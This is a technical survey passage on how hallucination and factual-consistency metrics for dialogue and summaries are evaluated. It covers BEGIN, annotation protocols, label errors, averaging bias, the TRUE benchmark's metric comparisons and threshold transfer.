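Small talk and admissions of ignorance are labeled generic, so a system that says little isn't counted as either accurate or hallucinating. Opinions still get the same label as false claims. Annotator agreement was 0.7 by Krippendorff's alpha, and about 70% of the replies were not attributable.

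An earlier version of BEGIN, which some later papers use, has different data and labels. It contains 8,113 replies from GPT-2 and T5, both trained only on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, and it divides unsupported replies into contradictions, hallucinations and off-topic replies. Annotators answered a series of questions about each sentence, mostly on five-point scales, and a program converted the answers into labels.

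Dziri and colleagues dropped these subtypes because annotators could not apply them consistently. Agreement, measured by alpha, averaged about 0.41 across the questions. Some of the disagreement came from the questionnaire, because annotators who differed on an early question saw different follow-up questions. The categories also overlapped, and in the development data 78% of the generic replies and 71% of the off-topic ones may also have contained hallucinated information.

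One source referred to a former director of pediatric neurosurgery at Johns Hopkins only as "he". The reply called him Oppenheimer and placed him in neonatal medicine or ophthalmology. An annotator cannot tell whether the reply gives the right man an invented specialty or discusses the wrong man, but the source does not support the reply in either case. Contradictions, the clearest subtype, made up only 0.6% of the development data. Merging the subtypes made the labels more reliable, but a benchmark that uses the merged labels cannot show whether a metric catches wrong dates better than it catches made-up anecdotes.

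### Human replies are mostly unattributable

The systems had learned from conversations in which people had also often ignored the source. For *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models* (Dziri, Milton and colleagues, 2022), two linguists examined 200 human replies from each of the three training corpora. They used labels based on BEGIN's but recorded replies that were only partly unsupported separately. They also labelled replies by models trained on each corpus, including GPT-2 and CTRL, a version of GPT-2 trained to stay close to the source.

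| Corpus | Human replies, wholly unsupported | Human replies, partly unsupported | Human total | GPT-2 total | CTRL total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wizard of Wikipedia* | 19.7% | 42.3% | 62.0% | 81.2% | 36.0% |
| CMU_DoG | 61.4% | 5.1% | 66.5% | 81.5% | 67.0% |
| TopicalChat | 46.8% | 17.1% | 63.9% | 79.0% | 65.2% |

The linguists' agreement on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89. Four trusted crowdworkers labelled another 4,000 human replies from the dataset and judged 74.4% of them at least partly unsupported, a higher share than the linguists had found.

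These rates count unsupported replies, which may still be true. Between 51% and 62% of the unsupported human replies, depending on the corpus, mainly disclosed opinions, feelings or personal experience. In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, the source describes where Kentucky is, and the human speaker replies "my parents are from kentucky!" before mentioning a few visits. Such replies are natural in conversation, and the crowdworkers who wrote them were free to use the source as they liked. However, a model trained on these replies learns to claim a personal history it does not have.

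The share of human replies judged to be supported depends on the protocol and the sample. Rashkin and colleagues found that 15.6% of interpretable human replies in *Wizard of Wikipedia* were attributable, while the two linguists judged that the source supported 32.7%. With about 200 replies in each study, chance is unlikely to explain the 17-point gap. The samples came from different parts of the corpus, and the annotators had different instructions.

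GPT-2 produced more unsupported replies than the people whose replies it was trained on, so imitation cannot fully explain the problem. CTRL did much better on *Wizard of Wikipedia*, but 42.0% of its replies there were "uncooperative", meaning the source supported them but they did not fit the conversation. Most of these replies copied large parts of the source.

### What eight metrics could tell apart

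Dziri and colleagues ran eight metrics on BEGIN: overlap metrics such as ROUGE, similarity metrics such as BERTScore, Q², and classifiers trained to predict the label.

On every overlap and similarity metric, the median score was higher for attributable replies than for the other two groups. But many unattributable replies also scored highly, and the scores for generic and unattributable replies overlapped so much that no threshold could separate them. Q² did not separate those two groups either. The median for generic replies was lower than for unattributable ones, probably because a vague reply has little in common with any source. A developer who chose replies by such a metric would tend to prefer an invented fact about New York to "I don't know much about NYC".

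The best classifier, based on T5, reached a macro F1 of only 45.9 across the three labels. Labelling every reply as unattributable would score about 27, since that label would get an F1 of 82 and the other two would get 0. Individual annotators matched the majority label with a precision of 96.4, though this figure is inflated because each annotator's own label counts towards the majority.

Ordinary NLI data was a poor preparation for this task, and T5 trained on MultiNLI scored only 34.6. Dziri and colleagues attribute this to the emphasis on contradiction in NLI datasets, whereas most unattributable replies add something that the source never mentions. They therefore generated about 8,000 training examples of their own:

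- For attributable examples, they took human replies that contained no first-person pronouns and shared at least a quarter of their words with the source.
- For unattributable examples, they altered a source sentence, for instance by swapping its subject and object or replacing its names, and had GPT-2 write a reply from the altered version. They also negated human replies, replaced adjectives with their opposites and borrowed replies from other conversations on the same topic.
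- For generic examples, they used GPT-2 with a setting that favours its most probable words.

T5 reached its score of 45.9 with these examples. They resemble FactCC's rule-generated errors, but a language model wrote many of the replies, so the errors appear in more natural sentences.

### How copied wording hides an error

Dziri and colleagues also sorted the replies by density, the average length of the word sequences a reply copies from its source. The false reply about Madonna's birth copies a sequence of six words, while the supported paraphrase, "That singer comes from Michigan", copies only one word.

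All the scoring metrics gave higher scores to replies with copied wording, for nearly every label. Unattributable replies that copied heavily scored higher on average than attributable replies that paraphrased, which is the reverse of the ranking a metric should produce. The classifiers had a similar bias. When the wording was copied, they recognised attributable replies more reliably but usually did worse on unattributable ones.

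Two GPT-2 replies in the early version of the paper show how this happens. One was "Most law schools only offer a 10 year program". Seven of its nine words (78%) are in the source, which has "the traditional three-year program" instead. The other reply was about Bob Ross, whom the source described as "an American painter, art instructor, and television host". The reply, "Yes, absolutely! He was an American painter and television host", is fully supported, but only seven of its ten words (70%) are in the source. The words "Yes", "absolutely" and "He" make it a better reply but lower its score. A filter that accepts replies above a set score on this measure could not accept the Bob Ross reply without also accepting the incorrect one about law schools.

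Copying is often a useful sign that a reply is supported, because a sentence copied whole from the source normally is. But a wrong reply can go undetected when a model copies most of a sentence and changes one detail. GPT-3.5 made this kind of error in its answer about the speed of dragonflies, so the problem did not end with GPT-2.

Q² was a partial exception. It also gave copied replies higher scores, but it was the only scoring metric that clearly separated attributable from unattributable paraphrased replies. This fits its design, because each question is about one fact, and matching the words around that fact adds little to the score.

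The metrics were also less reliable with longer sources. The average source has 27 words in *Wizard of Wikipedia*, 215 in CMU_DoG and 271 in TopicalChat. Replies from *Wizard of Wikipedia* scored higher than replies from the other two corpora, regardless of label. In CMU_DoG and TopicalChat, attributable replies scored almost the same as unattributable ones. A threshold chosen on *Wizard of Wikipedia* would therefore reject many supported replies elsewhere.

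Low recall on long passages explains some of this drop, but not why the classifiers also did worst on TopicalChat. The corpora differ in ways other than length, so these results do not show that length alone was responsible.

### Newer checkers on old replies

BEGIN's replies come from systems of the GPT-2 era, and current models may make different errors. Lewis and colleagues updated the checkers but kept the old replies. Their method, VISTA, uses a language model to split each turn into claims, drawing on the conversation to work out what pronouns refer to. The model then checks each claim against the source and the claims kept from earlier turns. It sorts the claims it cannot verify into four groups: contradicted, lacking evidence, out of scope (opinions, personal experience and conversational remarks) and abstention (refusals and admissions of ignorance).

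Lewis and colleagues compared VISTA against two other methods. One uses a single prompt to have a judge rule on the whole reply. The other, FActScore, which came earlier, checks claims without using the conversation. The table gives each method's accuracy with GPT-5 as the model. FADE consists of GPT-2 replies based on a database of facts.

| Benchmark | VISTA | FActScore | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
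| BEGIN (500 replies) | 87.2% | 71.0% | 70.0% |
| FaithDial | 79.5% | 67.0% | 64.7% |
| FADE | 63.4% | 59.9% | 59.5% |
| AIS (500 replies) | 60.2% | 59.2% | 57.4% |

The BEGIN sample appears to come from the early version, so these figures can't be compared with the macro F1 of 45.9. VISTA's lead over the single prompt may also be partly due to how the two methods treat opinions. In this comparison, VISTA counts a reply as unverifiable if it contains an opinion, as BEGIN does. The published text of the single prompt defines a hallucination as an unsupported factual claim, so a judge that followed it closely would not flag opinions.

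The benchmarks' original labels were another problem. Three linguistics students relabelled 227 turns from the four benchmarks claim by claim, with an agreement (alpha) of 0.83, and disagreed with the original verdict on 60 of them (26.4%). In 52 of these, the students found something unverifiable in a turn that the original annotators had accepted. The first author traced 34 of the 52 to unsupported or contradicted facts and 18 to opinions or expressions of uncertainty. Annotators probably notice more when they check a reply claim by claim, but the students also had different instructions from the original annotators, and the study cannot separate the two causes.

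The students' labels also show that a single "unattributable" label combines different kinds of claims. Of the 470 claims they could not verify, 213 lacked evidence, only 8 contradicted the source, 227 were out of scope, and 22 were abstentions. The last two groups, which make up more than half of the total, were not factual errors.

VISTA with GPT-5 matched the new labels on 92.5% of turns, but calling every turn unverifiable would have matched them on 83.3%. Of the 213 individual claims that lacked evidence, GPT-5 accepted 41, while Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters accepted 109. Lewis and colleagues did not sort these errors by how much wording the claims shared with the source, so it is unclear whether copied wording still misleads the newer checkers.

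Splitting replies into claims can also lose information. In a separate test, VISTA with DeepSeek-V3 classified 500 responses to user requests as either abstentions or ordinary answers, with 90.6% accuracy. Some of its errors came from the splitting step. When an assistant refused to supply other people's passwords and explained why, the list of claims included the explanation but left out the refusal.

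Contradictions between turns were harder to detect. Lewis and colleagues used 250 conversations in which a speaker contradicts an earlier turn, and VISTA with GPT-5 caught only 15.2% of the contradictions. For example, two claims might be that the assistant's brother lives in the city and that he lives out of town, which could both be true if the assistant has two brothers. When the prompts included the whole conversation, GPT-5 caught 86.4%, about the same as the 86.8% caught with the single prompt.

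## Human labels on summaries: how they were collected and re-examined

Summaries contain few greetings or personal opinions, so annotating them avoids most of the difficulties of dialogue. Annotators still have to check several claims against a whole article, and researchers have set this task in very different ways. Maynez and colleagues had annotators mark words, QAGS used a vote on each sentence, *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) collected ratings from 1 to 5, and FRANK records types of error. To compare metrics across all four collections, *TRUE* converts each set of judgments to a yes or a no.

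| Test set | What annotators recorded | Consistent in *TRUE* if | Share consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maynez and colleagues, XSum | Unsupported words | Most annotators found no hallucination | 10.2% |
| QAGS, CNN/DailyMail | Yes or no for each sentence | Every sentence won a majority | 48.1% |
| QAGS, XSum | Yes or no for each sentence | Every sentence won a majority | 48.5% |
| FRANK | Errors in each sentence | Every sentence won a majority | 33.2% |
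| SummEval | Ratings from 1 to 5 | All three experts gave 5 | 81.6% |

### Marking unsupported words

Maynez and colleagues trained fluent English speakers in two pilot studies. Three of them then read each of 2,500 XSum summaries alongside its article and marked every stretch of text that the article did not support. Their word-level agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.67 to 0.73, depending on which person or model wrote the summaries.

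Annotators marked repetition and incoherence in a separate task, without seeing the article. These faults had almost no correlation with the faithfulness labels (0.06 and 0.07), so how smoothly a summary read was a poor guide to whether the article supported it.

Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated only if all three annotators marked the same word, and by that rule 23.4% of the summaries are faithful. Under the majority vote used in the *TRUE* benchmark, only 10.2% are consistent. Because the rules differ, about 330 summaries have opposite labels in the original paper and the benchmark, even though both use the same annotations.

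### Voting on sentences

For QAGS, Wang, Cho and Lewis hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers compared each summary sentence with the article and voted on whether it was consistent. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51 for CNN/DailyMail and 0.34 for XSum. *FEQA* (2020) also found lower agreement on XSum's more abstractive summaries, which suggests that errors are harder for people to catch when a summary rewords its source, as they are for metrics.

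Workers had to mark ungrammatical sentences as inconsistent. An accurate but ungrammatical sentence therefore counts as an error, and a metric that only detects bad grammar gets some credit.

For XSum, Wang, Cho and Lewis also put the journalist's summary sentence back at the top of the article, because summaries often contained facts, such as first names, that the rest of the article lacked. With that sentence restored, the article would support the year 2016 in the summary about Zac Goldsmith. This may partly explain why 48.5% of the XSum summaries in QAGS are consistent, compared with 10.2% in the set from Maynez and colleagues. QAGS also used a newer summariser, BART.

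The original QAGS label is the share of a summary's sentences that most workers accepted. A summary with one rejected sentence out of three therefore scores 0.67, but *TRUE* labels it inconsistent.

FRANK contains 2,250 machine summaries from CNN/DailyMail and XSum, and three annotators labeled each sentence. Its error types draw on frame semantics, which describes an event through its participants and their roles, and on theories of how sentences in a text connect. *TRUE* drops the error types because most other datasets have no equivalent.

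Even the conversion of FRANK to yes or no has more than one version. *TRUE* takes a majority vote on each sentence and then requires every sentence to pass. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, describe a version used for SummaC that accepts a summary if most annotators found no error anywhere in it. The two can disagree, as in this invented case:

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Majority |
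|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | error | no error | no error | no error |
| Sentence 2 | no error | error | no error | no error |
| Whole summary | error | error | no error | error |

Voting by sentence makes this summary consistent, while voting on the whole makes it inconsistent.

### Rating whole summaries

SummEval collected human ratings of 16 systems' summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Five Mechanical Turk workers and three experts who had each written papers on summarisation scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, using the same instructions. Agreement between annotators across the four ratings, measured by alpha, was 0.49 for the workers and 0.41 for the experts.

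The experts then re-examined scores that differed by more than two points. They could see one another's first scores, and alpha rose to 0.71. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reports the experts' agreement for each rating, including 0.80 for consistency but 0.40 for relevance. These figures probably overstate how well independent experts would agree, because seeing other scores could pull the experts towards the average, as Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge.

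The workers' average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. Three summaries of an article about a palace guard who slipped on a manhole cover show one reason:

| Summary | Consistency (experts) | Consistency (workers) | Fluency (experts) | Fluency (workers) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate and well written | 5.0 | 3.8 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| Fluent, with factual errors | 2.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
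| Accurate but repetitive | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.8 |

The fluent summary described the incident as "caught on a manhole cover", and the repetitive one as "caught on camera camera camera". The workers gave the fluent but false summary a higher consistency score than the repetitive one, so fluent errors can mislead people as well as metrics.

*TRUE* uses only the experts' scores and counts a summary as consistent only if all three experts gave it a 5, so a single 4 has the same effect as three 1s. Excluding the workers' scores removes their confusion between fluency and consistency, but the three systems that the experts scored lowest for consistency were also the three they scored lowest for fluency. A metric that measured only fluency would therefore rank some of SummEval's systems in the right order for consistency.

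### Wrong labels among the hard cases

For *TRUE*, Honovich and colleagues checked some of the labels by hand. They drew on all eleven of its datasets, including dialogue, and used the three best-performing metrics: an NLI model, SummaC and Q².

| Examples checked | Wrong labels |
|---|---|
| All three metrics disagreed with the label | 35 of 80 |
| One or two metrics disagreed with the label | 27 of 100 |
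| Random sample | 10 of 100 |

When all three metrics seemed to fail, the label was wrong almost half the time. Honovich and colleagues stress that this high rate applies only to hard examples. The random sample is small, so the true rate of wrong labels overall could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 18%. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect metric would appear to be wrong on one example in ten.

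### Minimum or mean

If one unsupported sentence makes a summary inconsistent, its label should equal the minimum of its sentence judgments. Zhang and colleagues suspect that annotators often accept a summary when most of its sentences are supported, which would bring the label closer to the mean. They call this averaging bias.

They lacked human labels for single sentences, so they had five open-weight language models judge each sentence in four benchmarks, leaving out one-sentence summaries. AggreFact-CNN (1,017 summaries) and AggreFact-Other (644 texts, mostly answers to questions) come from LLM-AggreFact. DiverSumm has 563 summaries of longer texts such as government reports and scientific papers, and HaluEval has 20,000 news summaries. Zhang and colleagues then correlated each benchmark's labels with the minimum and with the mean of the judges' verdicts. Each cell gives the minimum's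 correlation first:

| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

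The mean performs better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval. On each of the other two benchmarks, it performs better for only three judges, mostly by less than the margin of error.

If the mean outperforms the minimum, that is evidence of bias only if the judges make few mistakes, because false alarms hurt the minimum more than the mean, as they do with SummaC's sentence scores. Zhang and colleagues derive the error rate at which this effect alone would put the mean ahead, assuming that every sentence has the same independent chance of being supported and that judges err equally often on supported and unsupported sentences.

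Suppose that annotators apply the strict rule perfectly, that every summary has three sentences and that 90% of sentences have support. Their formulas then give these correlations with the label:

| Judge's error rate | Minimum | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| 15% | 0.46 | 0.48 |

The mean moves ahead just below a 10% error rate, although nobody in this example has averaged anything.

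Zhang and colleagues calculate a limit on the judges' error rates of 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN and 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and find that no limit applies to DiverSumm or HaluEval. To estimate the error rates, they labelled every sentence in 25 random summaries from each benchmark. The judges erred on 12% to 16% of sentences on AggreFact-CNN and 14% to 29% on AggreFact-Other, so the estimates are below the limits. Zhang and colleagues also claim that the confidence intervals lie below the limits, but in their own table all five intervals for AggreFact-CNN extend to at least 22%. Each limit is also uncertain, because it depends on the share of supported sentences in the same 25 summaries. If the true share were 90%, as in the example, every judge would be too inaccurate for the test.

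According to the appendix to *Averaging Bias*, HaluEval labels each summary by its source, not by annotators' judgments. Half of the summaries are CNN/DailyMail's reference summaries, which count as faithful by definition. ChatGPT wrote the other half, with instructions to make them plausible but factually wrong. HaluEval seems to provide the strongest evidence, with margins of only 0.01, but that evidence depends on these labels.

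The reference summaries are not reliably faithful. SummEval's experts gave them an average consistency score of 4.47, lower than most systems' scores, because they often contain links and teasers for other articles. A reference summary keeps its "faithful" label in HaluEval even if one of its sentences has no support. The labels can therefore resemble a mean without any human judgment, so the HaluEval result is not evidence of how annotators behave.

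AggreFact-Other is also a poor test of whether annotators average over sentences. Of the sentences that Zhang and colleagues sampled from it, 54% were fragments or too unclear to judge. After they dropped these, only 4% of the sampled summaries mixed supported and unsupported sentences. In the rest, correct sentence scores have the same minimum and mean, so annotators had almost no opportunity to average. The maximum, which accepts a summary if any sentence is supported, also correlated better with the human labels than the minimum did for all five judges. Annotators are unlikely to follow that rule, so fragments and judge errors probably explain much of the gap.

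In AggreFact-CNN, 399 labels come from SummEval's ratings of whole summaries. The other 618 come from collections in which annotators marked particular errors, and benchmark makers later combined the marks into one label. Averaging by annotators cannot easily explain these 618 labels.

None of this proves that annotators follow the strict rule. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the mean led by only 0.03 on AggreFact-CNN even when 60% of the labels came from averaging. The small gaps on AggreFact-CNN and DiverSumm are therefore compatible with either a large bias or no bias.

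The manual review is more direct evidence that annotators missed errors. From each benchmark, Zhang and colleagues reviewed up to 25 summaries that had a "faithful" label but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence.

| Benchmark | "Faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 |
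| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 |

These numbers are small, and the paper's authors did the reviewing. Their screen hid the judges' verdicts, but they reviewed only sentences that all five judges had flagged, so they could infer the verdicts. Some of the confirmed errors are leftover web page text, such as an invitation to click for more Manchester United news, which other annotators might reasonably ignore.

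Others are plain mistakes. One SummEval summary said Barcelona were six points clear, while the article said the manager was six games away from the title. The summary is labeled "consistent", so all three experts must have given it a 5. They probably overlooked the error, since an expert who noticed it but found the rest accurate would more likely have given a 4.

Missed errors can produce the same pattern as averaging. If an annotator has a 60% chance of noticing each false sentence, a summary with one false sentence passes 40% of the time and a summary with two passes 16% of the time. Labels then depend on the number of false sentences, as they would if annotators averaged, even though the annotator rejects every summary in which they notice an error. The correlations are consistent with both explanations. Clearer instructions might stop annotators from averaging, while having them check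 one sentence at a time would help more with missed errors.

Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern within sentences, which they split into about five claims each. The mean beat the minimum for all five judges on two further datasets. But when they reviewed 20 sentences in which all five judges had flagged a claim, they confirmed an error in only 9, so the judges were often wrong together. By their formulas, if 95% of claims have support, an error rate of 5% is enough for the mean to beat the minimum.

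### Adjudicating between labels and models

In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) re-examined the labels of SummEval and the CNN/DailyMail part of QAGS. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash checked each summary, gave a reason and quoted the first hallucinated phrase they found. The two models and the original label did not all agree on 41 of 235 QAGS summaries and 242 of 1,600 SummEval summaries.

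Two of the paper's authors adjudicated all 41 QAGS conflicts and the first 100 from SummEval. They worked separately at first and agreed on 88% and 83% of cases, then discussed the rest. Where both models had contradicted the label, the adjudicators sided with the models in 71% of the QAGS cases and 87% of the SummEval cases. The paper's percentages correspond to these counts:

| Dataset | Both models said inconsistent | Both models said consistent |
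|---|---|---|
| QAGS | upheld in 9 of 10 | upheld in 6 of 11 |
| SummEval | upheld in 34 of 34 | upheld in 21 of 29 |

The adjudicators almost always agreed with the models when both reported an error, but much less often when both found none. This may be because the original annotators had overlooked errors. A simpler explanation is that the models' output influenced the adjudicators, who saw the original label and both models' reasons and quoted phrases. A specific claim of error is easier to accept than a statement that nothing is wrong. The adjudicators also used their own definitions of hallucination, which may have been stricter than the original instructions. When discussion failed, a majority vote that included the two models' verdicts settled the case.

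The adjudicators overturned 22 QAGS labels, or 9% of that dataset, including labels that conflicted with only one of the models. They also overturned 78 of the 100 disputed SummEval labels they reviewed. If the same share of the other 142 disputed labels were wrong, about 12% of SummEval's labels would be wrong. Both estimates are close to the 10% in the random sample from *TRUE*, which is somewhat reassuring, although the adjudicators, like Seo and colleagues, never checked labels that matched every model's prediction.

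Most of the overturned labels changed from consistent to inconsistent. Seo and colleagues' corrections to AggreFact-CNN, which includes SummEval summaries, were mostly from inconsistent to consistent. However, their balanced sample gives extra weight to mistakes in the rarer "unsupported" class. It is still unclear from these re-examinations whether annotators are generally too lenient.

### What agreement with these labels shows

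Wrong labels limit the score any metric can reach. If Atasoy and colleagues were right about every SummEval conflict, and the unexamined conflicts resemble the first 100, a perfect metric would disagree with about 10% of the "consistent" labels and 18% of the "inconsistent" ones. Its balanced accuracy would be about 86%.

Random labelling errors would pull good metrics' scores towards 50% without changing their ranking much. The labelling errors in these datasets are probably not random, since annotators are most likely to miss subtle factual errors. A metric that misses the same factual errors is scored as correct, while one that catches them is scored as raising false alarms. Zhang and colleagues point out that if annotators do average, a metric that averages will also agree with them more often than one that applies the strict rule.

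A metric's agreement with human labels also depends on how the test set's summaries were produced. Most systems in SummEval copy heavily, and the average length of the copied passages had a Kendall's tau of 0.65 with the experts' consistency scores for whole systems. Only two of the metrics tested correlated more strongly with those scores. A metric with a high correlation on SummEval may therefore be doing little more than recognising copied text, which would be of limited use on XSum.

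A large gap between two metrics on several of these datasets is good evidence that the higher-scoring one detects more of the errors that annotators notice. A gap of two or three points on a single dataset could come from the labels alone. To show that a strict metric is right when it disagrees with the labels, researchers need new judgments of individual sentences or claims from people who have not seen any metric's scores.

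## TRUE: twelve metrics compared on eleven datasets

Developers had mostly tested consistency metrics on the kind of text each was designed for, such as news summaries for QAGS and SummaC and dialogue for Q². *TRUE* compares twelve metrics on the same eleven datasets, in which every example has a source, a text and a yes-or-no consistency label. Five of the datasets contain summaries. Three contain dialogue: the early version of BEGIN, the replies labelled for Q², and DialFact, a set of factual claims made in conversation. FEVER and VitaminC contain claims to verify against Wikipedia. PAWS contains pairs of sentences that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning. In one pair, the first sentence has Tommy Lee as producer and Michael Beinhorn on drums, and the second swaps their roles.

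### Why AUC replaced correlations between systems

Honovich and colleagues wanted metrics that could filter out inconsistent outputs and clean training data. Both uses require a decision about each text, and correlating average scores for whole systems cannot show how well a metric makes those decisions.

System-level correlations are also imprecise. SummEval has human ratings for 16 systems on 100 articles, and Deutsch and colleagues calculated a 95% confidence interval of −0.09 to 0.84 for the correlation between ROUGE-2 and the relevance ratings. ROUGE-2 could therefore be useless or very good at ranking these systems. ROC AUC compares individual outputs, so SummEval provides 1,600 labelled summaries instead of 16 averages. ROC AUC also lets researchers compare metrics whose scores are on different scales.

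The table shows average AUC as a percentage, so random scoring would get 50. The averages leave out FEVER and VitaminC because SummaC's NLI model was trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER.

| Metric | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| Mean of the three best metrics' scores | 86.0 |
| NLI model on the whole text | 81.5 |
| SummaC | 81.4 |
| Q² | 80.7 |
| BARTScore | 72.2 |
| FactCC | 66.7 |
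| Word-overlap F1 | 63.8 |

The three best single metrics score almost the same. BARTScore, which uses the probability a BART model assigns to the output, scores more than eight points lower. Approaches not based on entailment or questions can also work. CTC, a late addition to the paper's appendix, predicts which words the source doesn't support and averaged 79.4.

Model size accounts for some of these differences. The NLI model and this version of Q² both use an 11-billion-parameter T5, and a smaller T5 trained on the same NLI data averaged only 76.8. But *WeCheck* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reached 84.8 with 435 million parameters by training a checker on real model outputs, with labels inferred from the scores of three other metrics. Some of that gain may come from training on text similar to the test data, including PAWS pairs and replies from the two chatbots in the Q² dataset.

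Averaging the three best metrics works much like a majority vote. The average correctly classified 25,761 texts that at least one of the three metrics misclassified, and in 85.2% of these cases only one metric was wrong.

### Where the ranking changes

| Dataset | NLI model | SummaC | Q² | Word-overlap F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum summaries, Maynez and colleagues | 77.9 | 71.3 | 68.7 | 46.2 |
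| XSum summaries, QAGS | 83.8 | 78.1 | 70.9 | 51.1 |
| CNN/DailyMail summaries, QAGS | 82.1 | 80.9 | 83.5 | 63.8 |
| SummEval | 80.5 | 81.7 | 78.8 | 61.4 |
| Replies labelled for Q² | 72.7 | 77.4 | 80.9 | 65.9 |
| DialFact | 77.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 72.3 |
| BEGIN, early version | 82.6 | 82.0 | 79.7 | 86.4 |
| PAWS | 86.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 51.1 |

The NLI model scores about 13 points higher than Q² on the QAGS summaries from XSum but about eight points lower on two of the dialogue datasets. One of those is Q²'s own dataset, in which the metric's designers labelled the replies, but the other, DialFact, has different authors.

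On the early BEGIN data, word-overlap F1 beat the three best metrics. Supported replies had an average overlap of 0.553 with their source, compared with 0.207 for the rest, a gap more than twice as large as in any other dataset. The labels probably explain much of the gap. *TRUE* counts generic and off-topic replies as inconsistent, and these share few words with the source. Contradictions, which can keep most of the source's wording, were very rare. A metric could therefore do well by recognising replies that ignored the source, even if it missed factual errors such as wrong dates.

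In PAWS, by contrast, consistent and inconsistent pairs have almost the same average word overlap (0.938 and 0.934), so F1 is hardly better than guessing. ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, still reached 82.2, because swapping Lee and Beinhorn keeps the same words but shortens that sequence.

### What the best metrics missed

Honovich and colleagues read 180 texts that at least one of the three best metrics had misclassified. About a third had wrong labels. In 21 texts, the metrics had missed a small error in an otherwise correct text.

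One source reports that French police interviewed the presidential candidate François Fillon and his wife Penelope over claims that she "was paid for fake work". The summary says the claims were that she "worked illegally". These are different accusations, since the source questions whether she did any real work and the summary accepts that she did. Q² gave the summary a high score because most of its questions got the same answer from both texts. The paper doesn't list the questions, but they could have looked like these:

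| Phrase chosen | Question | Answer from the source | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| François Fillon | Which candidate did police question? | francois fillon | 1 |
| Penelope | What is the name of his wife? | penelope | 1 |
| police | Who questioned the couple? | French police | 1 |
| claims | What did police ask the couple about? | claims she was paid for fake work | 1 |

"Worked illegally" is not a noun phrase, so Q² would never select it as an answer. A question such as "Who worked illegally?" would expose the error because the source has no answer to it, but the mean score would still be 4/5. Honovich and colleagues suggest using the minimum score instead. This would not help SummaC here, because the summary is a single sentence and has only one score.

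Newer checkers have a similar weakness. *Verify with Caution* tested five, including GPT-4 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck. In summaries and long answers, the checkers detected only about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their word pairs with the source.

Metrics also marked consistent replies as inconsistent because of personal statements. In 10 of the 62 dialogue replies that Honovich and colleagues read, a metric treated a remark about the speaker as a factual claim. One reply correctly reported that cognitive behavioural therapy and gradual exercise could help in some cases, then added that the speaker was going to try them. SummaC and the NLI model both marked the reply as inconsistent, probably because of that last remark.

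The AUC of all three metrics also fell when sources were longer than 200 tokens (words and punctuation marks), although the NLI model and Q² stayed above 82.5 even for sources longer than 500 tokens. Length may not be the cause, because the long sources are nearly all news articles from the summary datasets. In *TRUE*, sources for summaries average between 318 and 548 tokens, and those for every other task average fewer than 60. Among the summary datasets, the three metrics did best on FRANK, which has the longest sources.

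### Choosing a threshold for new data

Anyone who uses a metric as a filter has to set a threshold, usually without labels for the texts to be filtered. AUC does not show whether a threshold chosen on other data will work. A metric may give lower scores to all the texts in a dataset where the summaries paraphrase more, which can make the threshold too high without changing the AUC.

Opitz (2024), in *Schroedinger's Threshold*, measured this problem on nine of *TRUE*'s datasets. To test a metric on one dataset, Opitz used the other eight to fit a logistic curve that converts a score $s$ into a probability that the text is consistent:

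$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 s)}}$$

Texts with a probability above 0.5 count as consistent, so the threshold is $s = -\beta_0/\beta_1$. For comparison, Opitz also fitted the curve on 80% of each dataset and tested it on the remaining 20%.

| Metric | AUC | Accuracy, fitted on the same dataset | Accuracy, fitted on the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model | 81.5 | 75.7 | 74.0 |
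| SummaC | 81.4 | 77.7 | 73.6 |
| Q² | 80.7 | 79.3 | 75.0 |
| QuestEval | 71.4 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| BARTScore | 72.2 | 70.2 | 58.2 |
| FactCC | 66.7 | 69.1 | 55.4 |

The last two columns show how much accuracy each metric loses when its threshold comes from other data. The three best metrics lose two to four points, while BARTScore loses 12 and FactCC loses 14. The NLI model's drop from 81.5 to 74.0 doesn't measure this loss, because it compares an AUC with an accuracy. A developer who saw only the AUC figures would expect BARTScore to be a mediocre filter, but on new data it is hardly better than random guessing.

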